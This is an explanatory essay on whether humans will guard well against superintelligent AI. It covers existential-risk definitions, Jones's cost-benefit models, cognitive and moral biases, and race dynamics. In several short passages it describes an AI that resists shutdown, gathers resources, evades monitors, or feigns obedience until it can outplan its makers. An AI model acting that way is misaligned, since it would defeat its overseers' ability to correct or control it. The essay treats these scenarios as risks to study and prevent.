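# How well humans will protect themselves from superintelligent AI, given fear, moral bias and self-interest

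## What it would mean to protect ourselves well

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies say they are trying to, and some of their leaders have joined independent researchers in warning that it could do catastrophic harm. If the danger is real, will individuals, companies and governments plan for it, and choose well when it arrives? Answering that requires first defining what it means to plan and choose well.

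Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, requires it to surpass people only in "virtually all economically relevant domains". People disagree more about why it would be dangerous. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two routes to disaster. People might misuse a capable system or have an accident with it, for instance by making a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. Or the system itself might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The argument for this second route starts with the difficulty designers have in specifying exactly what they want. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can achieve little once switched off. If it can also improve its own intelligence, it may be far more intelligent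 than its makers by the time they notice the mistake, and able to outplan them when they try to fix it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded a world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could recover from either, however horrible. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is too simple a definition, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and the catastrophe would be to die out early. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term for extinction, since that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. The wider sense is more useful for AI, though, because it includes a world in which machines permanently overruled people, even if nobody died.

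Experts dispute how large the danger is. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that the economist Charles Jones cites, the median estimate of the danger was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists working on the subject take the harm for granted and never ask what incentives a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from ours) would have to help or hurt people. People can respond well or badly before this dispute is settled, because even a 1% danger warrants some protection, though much less than a 50% danger would.

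### Planning, choosing, and two ways to go wrong

A company could easily be good at planning, which means making rules in advance, and bad at choice, which means deciding under pressure, or the reverse. Suppose a company writes down in January that it will stop training any model that learns to evade its monitors. In September its engineers see ambiguous signs that a model has learned to do this, and a rival is three weeks from a release. The foresight that went into writing the rule doesn't ensure that the company will keep it.

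Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who must fix how an AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers, before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan compared the fixed rule with the one a fully informed regulator would have chosen from the same options. The fixed rule did almost as well, except where safety work also speeds up capability research. So ignorance looks like a weak reason not to plan, though planners often give it. But the model has only one company, which obeys the regulator, and therefore leaves out the September problem.

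When people do fail, it matters whether they misjudged or just acted in their own interest. A bias is a systematic error of judgment. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people judge the same thing, but a bias pushes their judgments in the same direction. A moral bias is a bias in judging what is right, who is to blame or how much a loss matters. One example is feeling that the deaths of eight billion people are hardly worse than the deaths of one billion.

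An executive with a conflict of interest may see the risk fully and without bias, yet still race to build AI because her company takes the profit while everyone shares the danger. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where the choice that is best for each party leaves all of them worse off. Each company's leaders reason that the others will carry on regardless, so they may as well carry on too, and perhaps do it more safely.

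The remedies are different. Better information, careful discussion and good procedures can reduce a bias. They do nothing for the executive who already has the probability right; for her one needs liability, taxes, law or a treaty. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list reasons not to expect humanity to avoid extinction by default, and the list mixes the two kinds of failure. People struggle to estimate the probability of rare events, which is a bias. They may discount the value of future lives without justification, which is a moral bias. Policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and that one looks mostly like interest, since an official gets little credit for a disaster that fails to happen under a successor. (The two can also feed each other. It is easier to believe that a risk is small when one's salary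 depends on it.)

### Four tests

People protect themselves well if they respond to the actual hazard early enough, in proportion to the risk, and for as long as the hazard lasts.

It is hard to know what counts as "early enough". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Gan's model gives some reason to hurry, because safety knowledge that a company acquires early protects it from then on. In one scenario, where catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, shifting computing power from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the probability to 51%. As Gan says, these figures follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real ones. Gan's *Risk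 Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause for safety research can help more if it comes later, when stronger models make the research more productive and the results have less time to become outdated. Waiting also leaves the earlier stages unprotected, so the best timing depends on which effect is larger.

To direct our protections at the actual hazard, we have to know which one it is. Checks on who can order synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist who uses a capable chatbot, but they would do very little about an AI system pursuing its own goals. Some critics think the whole field has the wrong target because talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does today, such as misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. They are not persuaded by one of the main claims behind it, that such talk increases hype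 and investment. They find no evidence that it does, think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and argue that more money could pay for work on both present and future harms.

A well-meant response can also increase the danger. Gan distinguishes the danger that comes with each advance in capability from the danger that builds up each month a risky system is in use. In this model, slowing development doesn't change the danger from each advance, but it adds months of exposure. The extra time helps if people use it to learn how to make the systems safe, but if they learn nothing, the slowdown makes matters worse.

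Whether we keep safeguards in place deserves its own test, because even complete protection can do little to reduce long-term risk if it lapses early. Suppose the hazard rate (the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet) is 1%. The chance of catastrophe over fifty years is then about 40%. Safeguards that remove the danger completely for five years and then lapse reduce that chance only to about 36%. A short effort may be enough if the danger passes quickly, and Gan assumes that it ends once AI development reaches its final level, but nobody knows whether it would.

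Our protections can be too weak or too strong for the size of the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports. If the danger is tiny, that objection is strong, and so is the objection that patients would die of diseases AI would have helped to cure. Judging which side has the proportions wrong requires some way to measure the danger against the benefits we would give up.

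### A yardstick for proportion

US agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains how. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

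At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the person who faces it. That is more than a year of US output per head, which is around $85,000. But the $100,000 buys safety for the rest of a life, so it makes more sense to spread it over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arise, or roughly 5 to 10% of income each year.

Multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk may overstate what people would give up to avoid that risk. The EPA's rules typically reduce risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk all at once is ten times that, and people cannot pay more than they have. Spread over a decade, though, 1% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the top of the EPA's usual range. The $10 million figure is also somewhat low by now. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life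 in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for 2025.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model on this yardstick. It assumes that AI development goes ahead and that a single danger strikes, or fails to strike, at the end of a fixed period. Until then a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best split is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption, and Jones writes it as

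s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first puts in deliberately low numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. They multiply to 1.8%.

In the full model, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before it. In the baseline the danger is ten years off and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

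| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Danger is twenty years off | 10.2 |
| Future people, as many as are alive now, count too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main numbers at random, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

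That last figure deserves as much attention as the average. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured the size of that effect, so Jones assumes a range. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the recommendation drops from about a sixth of GDP to nothing. An average over such runs mostly reflects the assumed ranges. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, points out that Jones also doesn't say what the money would buy. Without knowing that, it is hard to judge whether the spending would work.

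Other calculations don't avoid this problem. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year even at a risk of about 1%, the low estimate they attribute to the AI scientist Yann LeCun. But their comparison assumes that this sacrifice guarantees safety. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but he concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

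So the model can't determine how much a government should spend. It does show that a small probability doesn't justify spending almost nothing, provided that something useful can be done. The column cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese, based on grant databases, that the world spends a little over $100 million a year on AI's existential risk. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion. The estimate probably misses much of what companies spend on their own safety teams, but even a figure a hundred times larger would be only about 3% of that $300 billion.

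The same economics can also justify taking large risks, so refusing all risk can be disproportionate too. In an earlier paper, which Jones summarises in slides from August 2025, the choice is whether to develop an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Someone who values each doubling of income equally would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. For people who care less about extra income, the limit falls to 2% or below. But even they would accept about 25% if the AI also halved the death rate from everything else, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. Jones adds that this holds even if the discount rate (how much less a planner values benefits for each year they are delayed) falls to zero.

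### Three forecasts

Some people expect humanity to fail these tests. They think misjudgment, moral bias, short-term interest and rivalry will defeat even those who see the danger coming.

Others expect that as warnings accumulate, the public and its representatives will discuss them, and institutions that got it wrong at first will correct course before the damage is permanent.

Still others worry most about fear, because frightened people may make the worst decisions. They may rush into the wrong remedy, give someone too much power, or race harder because they fear what a rival will do.

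## The view that people misjudge the danger and its moral weight

People who expect humanity to protect itself badly often start from the psychology of judgment. Many build on *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who was one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. He begins by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even a greedy company needs a world in which to make its profits. He argues that if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake, so it is important to know what mistakes people tend to make.

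Psychologists have found that people judge risks with heuristics, mental shortcuts that work quickly and are usually roughly right, but go wrong in predictable ways. These shortcuts rely heavily on memory and feeling, which are little help here because nobody remembers a human extinction or can feel eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky doesn't think people will judge the risk more accurately because the subject is important. In his view, the people in psychologists' experiments were already trying to get the answer right and failed because they didn't know how to do better, so telling them that humanity's survival depended on the answer would not have helped.

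Andrew Critch, who wrote *ARCHES* with David Krueger, applied this idea to the engineers who will have to decide whether a new AI system is safe. In 2018 he drafted a list of biases for that report, choosing ones that had survived psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings failed to recur in repeated experiments. The list never made it into the report. A prospective co-author worried that AI researchers wouldn't know the field. Critch worried that engineers would fall back on intuition because no mature science exists for telling whether a system is beyond human control, or whether its goals are compatible with our survival. They might persist with a design because they had already put years into it, or come to trust a system because they had grown used to it.

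In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang of Carleton University's cognitive science department describe how each of about twenty biases might affect developers, policymakers and the public.

### Errors about the facts

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky reports that people on flood plains often decline flood insurance, even when subsidies bring its price far below the average losses it covers. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, called them "prisoners of their experience" because the floods they had lived through set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Dams and levees can raise the average yearly loss from floods. Because they stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does much more damage.

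The news affects which examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up compared such errors with how two newspapers covered deaths and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, so people tended to overestimate the causes of death that the newspapers covered most.

Most people remember AI going wrong in small ways, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. If Kates was right, they will prepare for nothing worse than failures of that size, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from the mistake. But people also have vivid memories of films. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and Davies and Roy-Stang expect that someone who has just watched killer robots destroy the world will rate AI as more dangerous. Availability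 could therefore make the same person too worried about armed robots and too relaxed about a gradual loss of control, which is harder to dramatize.

Some of the flood evidence may have a simpler explanation than misjudgment. A homeowner who expects the government to pay for rebuilding loses little by going without insurance. That can't explain why people would ignore a risk of extinction, because no government would be left to compensate anyone.

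Scope neglect means valuing a loss almost the same whether it affects few or many. It falls between errors of fact and moral biases, since it concerns how much a number matters. In the standard experiment, researchers asked three groups how large a tax rise they would accept to pay for nets over oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and the last 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The most common explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and base their answer on how that picture makes them feel.

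People treat human deaths in a similar way. Carson and Mitchell raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, but the amount respondents would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

A planner with scope neglect might divide a budget badly by spending about as much on preventing an AI-assisted attack that could kill a million people as on preventing one that could kill everybody. Scope neglect less clearly explains why the whole budget is small, because people with no feeling for large numbers still have their own lives to lose. Jones's baseline calculation justified heavy spending using only the value people put on their own lives.

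People show their optimism about themselves most clearly when they predict how long their own work will take. Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students nearing the end of a year-long thesis when they realistically expected to hand it in, and when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than their realistic guess and 7 days longer than their worst case. In a later study, students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish a project, and only 45% met it.

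An AI company that promises to have safeguards ready before its next model is making the same kind of forecast. Its engineers are presumably just as optimistic about when the model will be finished, so both may be late, and the danger depends on which is delayed more. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend basing estimates on the record of at least five similar projects. That would help with an ordinary software release, but no such record exists for superintelligence because nobody has ever finished making one safe.

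Critch's list also includes people's tendency to believe they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or crash a car. A developer with this tendency would accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but assume that another company would build the dangerous one.

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really has. Ellen Langer defined it in 1975 as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant, and Presson and Benassi pooled 53 experiments on it in 1996. People show it even when chance alone decides the outcome. Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that financial traders who are more prone to the illusion perform worse, and that stress and competition strengthen it. This is a concern if the people who have to judge whether they control an AI system are racing to release it.

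An engineer who has seen a model obey thousands of instructions has good evidence that it will obey the next similar one, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it were far more capable and could gain by disobeying. A system hiding its aims would produce the same record of obedience. Davies and Roy-Stang propose an experiment in which people play a game with an AI partner that follows instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had. They admit that this design leaves out a partner that cooperates strategically until it no longer needs to.

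### Errors about what matters

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they disagree about how much worse it would be than a catastrophe that left some survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end humanity's future.

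Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of Parfit's question. They lowered his 99% to 80% to make it more believable that the survivors could recover. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was larger, and only 23% chose the gap between 80% and 100% of people dying.

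The researchers gave other participants different wordings. One replaced humans with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, and a third reminded people to think about the long-term consequences. The last described a future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. They then repeated the whole study with 855 Americans. The table gives the percentage who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was the larger.

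| Wording | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23 | 19 |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44 | 35 |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47 | 29 |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 |
| People die, and survival leads to a very good future | 77 | 67 |

Among Oxford students, the share who chose the second gap rose from 37% with the basic wording to 77% with the very good future. The researchers also questioned 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, and 86% of those who gave the expected ranking chose the second gap without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and neglect the future that would be lost through extinction.

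That conclusion alone doesn't show that the majority is biased. If a catastrophe killed 80% of eight billion people, 6.4 billion would die, and killing everyone would add 1.6 billion deaths. Anyone counting only deaths should say that the first gap is larger. That answer is wrong only if the people who would otherwise have lived later also count, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

The reminder is the most useful part of the experiment because it roughly doubled the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, even though it didn't argue that future lives are valuable. That suggests many people had never considered the future, rather than considered it and decided it didn't matter. However, the reminder was a bit leading, because it told people that after extinction "there will be no future for humanity". Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

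Omission bias is the tendency to prefer allowing harm to causing it, even when the harm allowed is greater. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Some philosophers' defence of a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it is weak in this case, because the child has the same interest in surviving whether the danger is the disease or the vaccine.

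With AI, the effect of omission bias depends on who has to act. A government may feel more responsible for banning a powerful system that would have cured patients than for failing to prevent a disaster, and the bias would then make it too permissive. For an engineer, releasing the system is the act, so the same bias would make her more cautious.

People can also avoid blame by staying ignorant. Suppose you can take either $6 or $5, and your choice also determines what a stranger receives. You don't know whether taking $6 would leave the stranger with $5 or $1, but you can click a button to find out for free. Dana, Weber and Kuang used a game like this in 2007 to study what they called moral wiggle room. Many players chose not to find out, and people behaved less fairly than when they knew what the stranger would get.

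A company that has promised to stop training any model that learns to evade its monitors can avoid finding out whether one has. A thorough test might oblige the company to stop, while a superficial one would let everyone carry on with a clear conscience. Davies and Roy-Stang describe a related habit, the ostrich effect, in which people avoid bad news about their own projects. They doubt that developers will cancel a project just because it looks unsafe to outsiders, and they want best practices and regulations that would have companies monitor their systems for early warnings. If outsiders ran the tests and published the results, the company could no longer avoid learning them.

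The comparison with the game is imperfect because its players risked only a stranger's money, whereas a developer who skips a test on a truly dangerous system also risks her own life. This gives her a selfish reason to run the test, though she may not feel it if she already believes the system is safe.

### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

People can also talk themselves into a convenient belief. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. An AI executive would want to believe that quitting is pointless because a less careful rival would take her place. Jones told Gilson that company leaders reason roughly this way.

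She could be right. Suppose a careful company knows that if it leaves the field, a careless rival will certainly build superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company stays, it has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, with only a 10% risk of catastrophe. Staying reduces the overall risk from 20% to 15%. A company that quit to avoid being responsible for a catastrophe would be making the same mistake as the parents who refuse the vaccine.

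But this result assumes that the rival behaves the same way whether the company stays or leaves. Suppose competition makes both companies hurry, and hurrying increases each one's risk by half, to 15% and 30%. Staying then produces an overall risk of 22.5%, which is worse than leaving. Or suppose the careful company's departure creates a 40% chance that the rival stops too, perhaps because governments take it as a warning. Leaving would then reduce the risk to 12%.

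The argument is sound if the rival really would go ahead, would be more dangerous, and would not speed up or take less care because of the competition. A company can investigate each of these conditions, at least roughly. A company that never does, or that would carry on whatever it found, is using the argument as an excuse.

The company's other actions also help show whether its leaders sincerely believe this argument. If they did, they would want to stop as soon as their rivals could be made to stop too. They would say so publicly, help work out how each side could check on the other, and use some of any lead to make their own system safer. If they instead opposed rules that would bind their rivals too, it would be hard to believe that the rivals were their reason for continuing.

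The argument is also suspicious when every company makes it. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. They may mean only that they are more careful than the worst of the five, which could be true of four of them. But then four careful companies have joined a race to keep out one careless one, and each additional entrant makes it more plausible that they are speeding up the race.

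An executive who holds a self-serving belief of this kind thinks she is doing the right thing, so her belief needs a different remedy from open self-interest. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest removing people with conflicts of interest from the decision. That is much harder when those people own the company and understand the system best.

### How well the evidence holds up

The findings vary widely in quality. Those on wilful ignorance are fairly well supported. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* confirmed the original result in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. The first meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and Leib, 2023), found that avoiding information reduces altruistic behaviour. It covered 22 studies and more than 6,000 participants, according to the website Big Think.

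The basic result about extinction appeared in all three of the public and student samples that Schubert and colleagues tested, but the sterility wording had no statistically significant effect in the American sample. The closest thing to a recent check on harm by omission is *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and Sany, 2021), which reports preregistered replications of a related effect, the preference for causing harm indirectly. The evidence for the illusion of control is older and comes from a pool of 53 experiments. If researchers left their failures unpublished, as they often did before the replication crisis, the pool would make the effect look stronger than it is.

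Some famous effects have shrunk when researchers repeated the experiments. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, 85% of people made it in the original experiment and 58% in a later one. They also warn that researchers dispute two other well-known ideas, that willpower runs out with use and that subtle social cues unconsciously change how people behave.

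In the later Linda experiment, modest payments for a correct answer cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, and talking to other participants also helped. Yudkowsky says that incentives commonly fail to eliminate biases, and cites an experiment in China that offered people the equivalent of three months' salary. He may be right that biases persist, since a third of the paid Linda participants still made the error, but it is too strong to conclude that people get no smarter when the stakes rise. The evidence on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, is mixed. Yudkowsky reports that payment made little or no difference, while Davies and Roy-Stang cite a newer study in which it helped.

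Mistakes that professionals make in their own field are more relevant to extinction risk than laboratory experiments with money. When researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way, each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. In another study, doctors examined patients with a cough. Of the patients they thought were about 88% likely to have pneumonia, fewer than 20% had it. Physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed at least one person.

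People can also fail to react to a danger that seems to threaten them personally. In one experiment, researchers let smoke into a room without telling participants that the danger was fake. Of the participants who were alone, 75% left to report the smoke. Only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it.

These examples show that expertise and personal danger don't reliably protect people from error. We can't use them to estimate how often serious organisations get serious things wrong, because Yudkowsky was collecting mistakes and had no reason to include correct predictions, such as bombs that had the yield physicists expected.

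### Why a list of biases cannot be added up

Even if every finding were solid, we couldn't tell from the lists whether people take superintelligence too lightly or too seriously. Some biases encourage complacency, and others, such as probability neglect (reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is), encourage alarm. Researchers measured one bias by how many dollars people would pay to save birds and another by how many days students underestimated they would need to finish a thesis. Nobody knows how to convert either measurement into an error about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang often describe the same bias working in both directions. Someone who follows the crowd, for instance, will be too frightened among pessimists and too calm among optimists. They also report that irrational optimism and irrational pessimism can coexist.

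Even a single bias can make people overestimate or underestimate the same danger, depending on how we describe it. People overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance).

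People will tend to overestimate or underestimate the same danger from AI depending on how it is described. One speaker might present it as a chain of five events, in which designers misstate a goal and the system seeks resources, hides what it is doing, improves itself and outplans its makers. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 33% chance, but listeners will tend to guess higher. If another speaker points out that many companies will build many systems over many years, and that any one of them could go wrong, listeners will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one does.

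Critch did offer a reason to expect the errors to lean one way. He argued that AI researchers have plenty of funding and are generally optimistic about their work, so exaggerated fear is not what holds AI development back. This is a sensible argument about developers, but it rests on who they are and what they want, and he could have made it without any list of biases. We can also learn little from it about voters or officials.

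People who worry about AI can make the same errors. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, a statement that later seemed to him like gibberish. He warns readers against citing biases to dismiss arguments they dislike, since a person who can always do this will never have to change her mind. He suggests that the psychology behind an argument doesn't matter if the argument has no factual errors.

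To find the direction of the total error, we would need to compare people's judgments with a benchmark. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely humanity was to go extinct within about a century, from any cause. The median answers were 5% and 15%. In a survey of 80 extinction-risk specialists, which they cite for comparison, the median was 6%. By that standard, the typical American estimate was slightly low and the typical Chinese estimate was well above the specialists' median, so neither group badly underestimated the danger.

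But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%. Another 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, and extinction came sixth, ahead of only transport and car crashes. These results are hard to interpret because people gave quite different answers to other questions. When the question mentioned no competing issue, 63% of the first American group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on reducing that risk, more than the average of 8.1% of GDP recommended in Jones's simulations for AI alone.

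If scope neglect caused the low ranking, correcting it should raise the ranking. The researchers tested this with 1,000 Americans. To make the greater scale of extinction stand out, they first asked half of the participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This group then required a lower probability for extinction, a median of 9.5% compared with 20% for the others, but was no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other current issues.

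In another experiment, some participants took a short course in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much it matters. The course had no effect on their priorities either. It lowered their median estimate of the danger from 12% to 5%, which is some evidence against the assumption that better reasoning would make people more worried.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on these percentages. The samples came from online panels between 2022 and 2024, and many people find probabilities difficult. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would go extinct, only 3.1% of participants said within 100 years, which doesn't fit well with a median estimate of 5% or more.

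Still, the experiments make it less likely that people neglect the danger because they think it is tiny or can't grasp how many would die, which is one simple version of the pessimistic view. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may instead care more about suffering happening now, or may agree that the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows how. Giving priority to present suffering is a moral position that many thoughtful people hold. Doubting that anyone knows how to reduce the risk could be a reasonable judgment about the evidence, and in Jones's model it could be a reason to spend nothing.

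## The view that self-interest and rivalry defeat planning

Better information won't help when people already understand the risk but have other reasons not to act on it. An executive may see the risk clearly and still race competitors to build superintelligent AI. Someone who cares far more about this year than about the next thirty may decide that prevention isn't worth the sacrifice. A politician who understands the danger may do little about it because voters reward her for other things.

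### Why more danger could mean less patience

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who accept the danger of extinction will have less incentive to prevent it. This is surprising, because a higher risk would seem to justify paying more for prevention.

Their argument starts from one ordinary reason people are impatient: they may die before they can enjoy a benefit they have put off. In their model, everyone has the same chance each year of dying individually, and there is also a chance that everyone dies together. A selfish person doesn't care which of these kills her, so if her own yearly risk is 1.25% and the extinction risk is 1%, she discounts next year's benefits by about 2.2%.

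Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself is more patient, because if she dies, her children can still enjoy the benefit. When births exactly replace deaths, her own mortality doesn't affect her discount rate, which is only 1%. But extinction would kill her children too. If she learns that the extinction risk is really 2%, her discount rate doubles from 1% to 2%, while the selfish person's rises only from 2.2% to 3.2%. So caring about one's descendants doesn't prevent extinction risk from making one impatient.

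This is a good argument about most investments. If the extinction risk is 5% a year, there is only an 8% chance that anyone will be around to cut down a forest that takes fifty years to grow. But preventing extinction is different, because it lowers the risk that made people impatient.

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

V = u / (r + M)

Here V is the value of the whole future, u is welfare per year, M is the hazard rate, and r is the rate at which people discount the future for reasons other than this hazard. Let u be 1 and r be 2%. The future is then worth 50 years of present welfare if the hazard rate is zero, and 25 years if it is 2%. The table shows the value, in years of present welfare, of three ways to lower the hazard rate permanently.

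| Hazard rate | Cut by 0.1 percentage points | Cut by one tenth | Cut to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.23 | 2.38 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 1.32 | 25.0 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.10 | 35.7 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.76 | 41.7 |

If prevention lowers the hazard rate by a fixed 0.1 percentage points, the paradox fully holds. The same project is worth about eleven times as much to people who face a 0.1% hazard as to people who face 5%, because the second group will probably die from the remaining 4.9% hazard anyway. If prevention removes a tenth of the hazard, it is worth most when the hazard rate is about equal to r. If it removes the whole hazard, there is no paradox, and people should pay more when the hazard is greater.

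So the paradox depends on how much of the risk prevention removes. One more safety test on one more model may reduce the risk only slightly. A reliable method of making superintelligence safe, or an enforced ban on building it, would remove a large fraction. Such solutions may be slow, and people may die while they wait. If a solution that removes all the risk takes ten years to work, it is worth 17.7 years of welfare at a 5% hazard and 12.5 years at 10%, still far more than the 1.9 years it is worth at 0.1%.

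Growiec and Prettner make one exception to their argument, for interventions that people believe will lower the risk, such as pausing dangerous AI work or funding safety research. This exception covers most of the prevention that anyone would want. The paradox still holds for people who despair, because those who think the danger is large and that nothing can be done about it have good reason to enjoy themselves while they can. Warnings could therefore backfire if they come without a believable remedy, and Coleman and colleagues suspected that many people already doubt that one exists.

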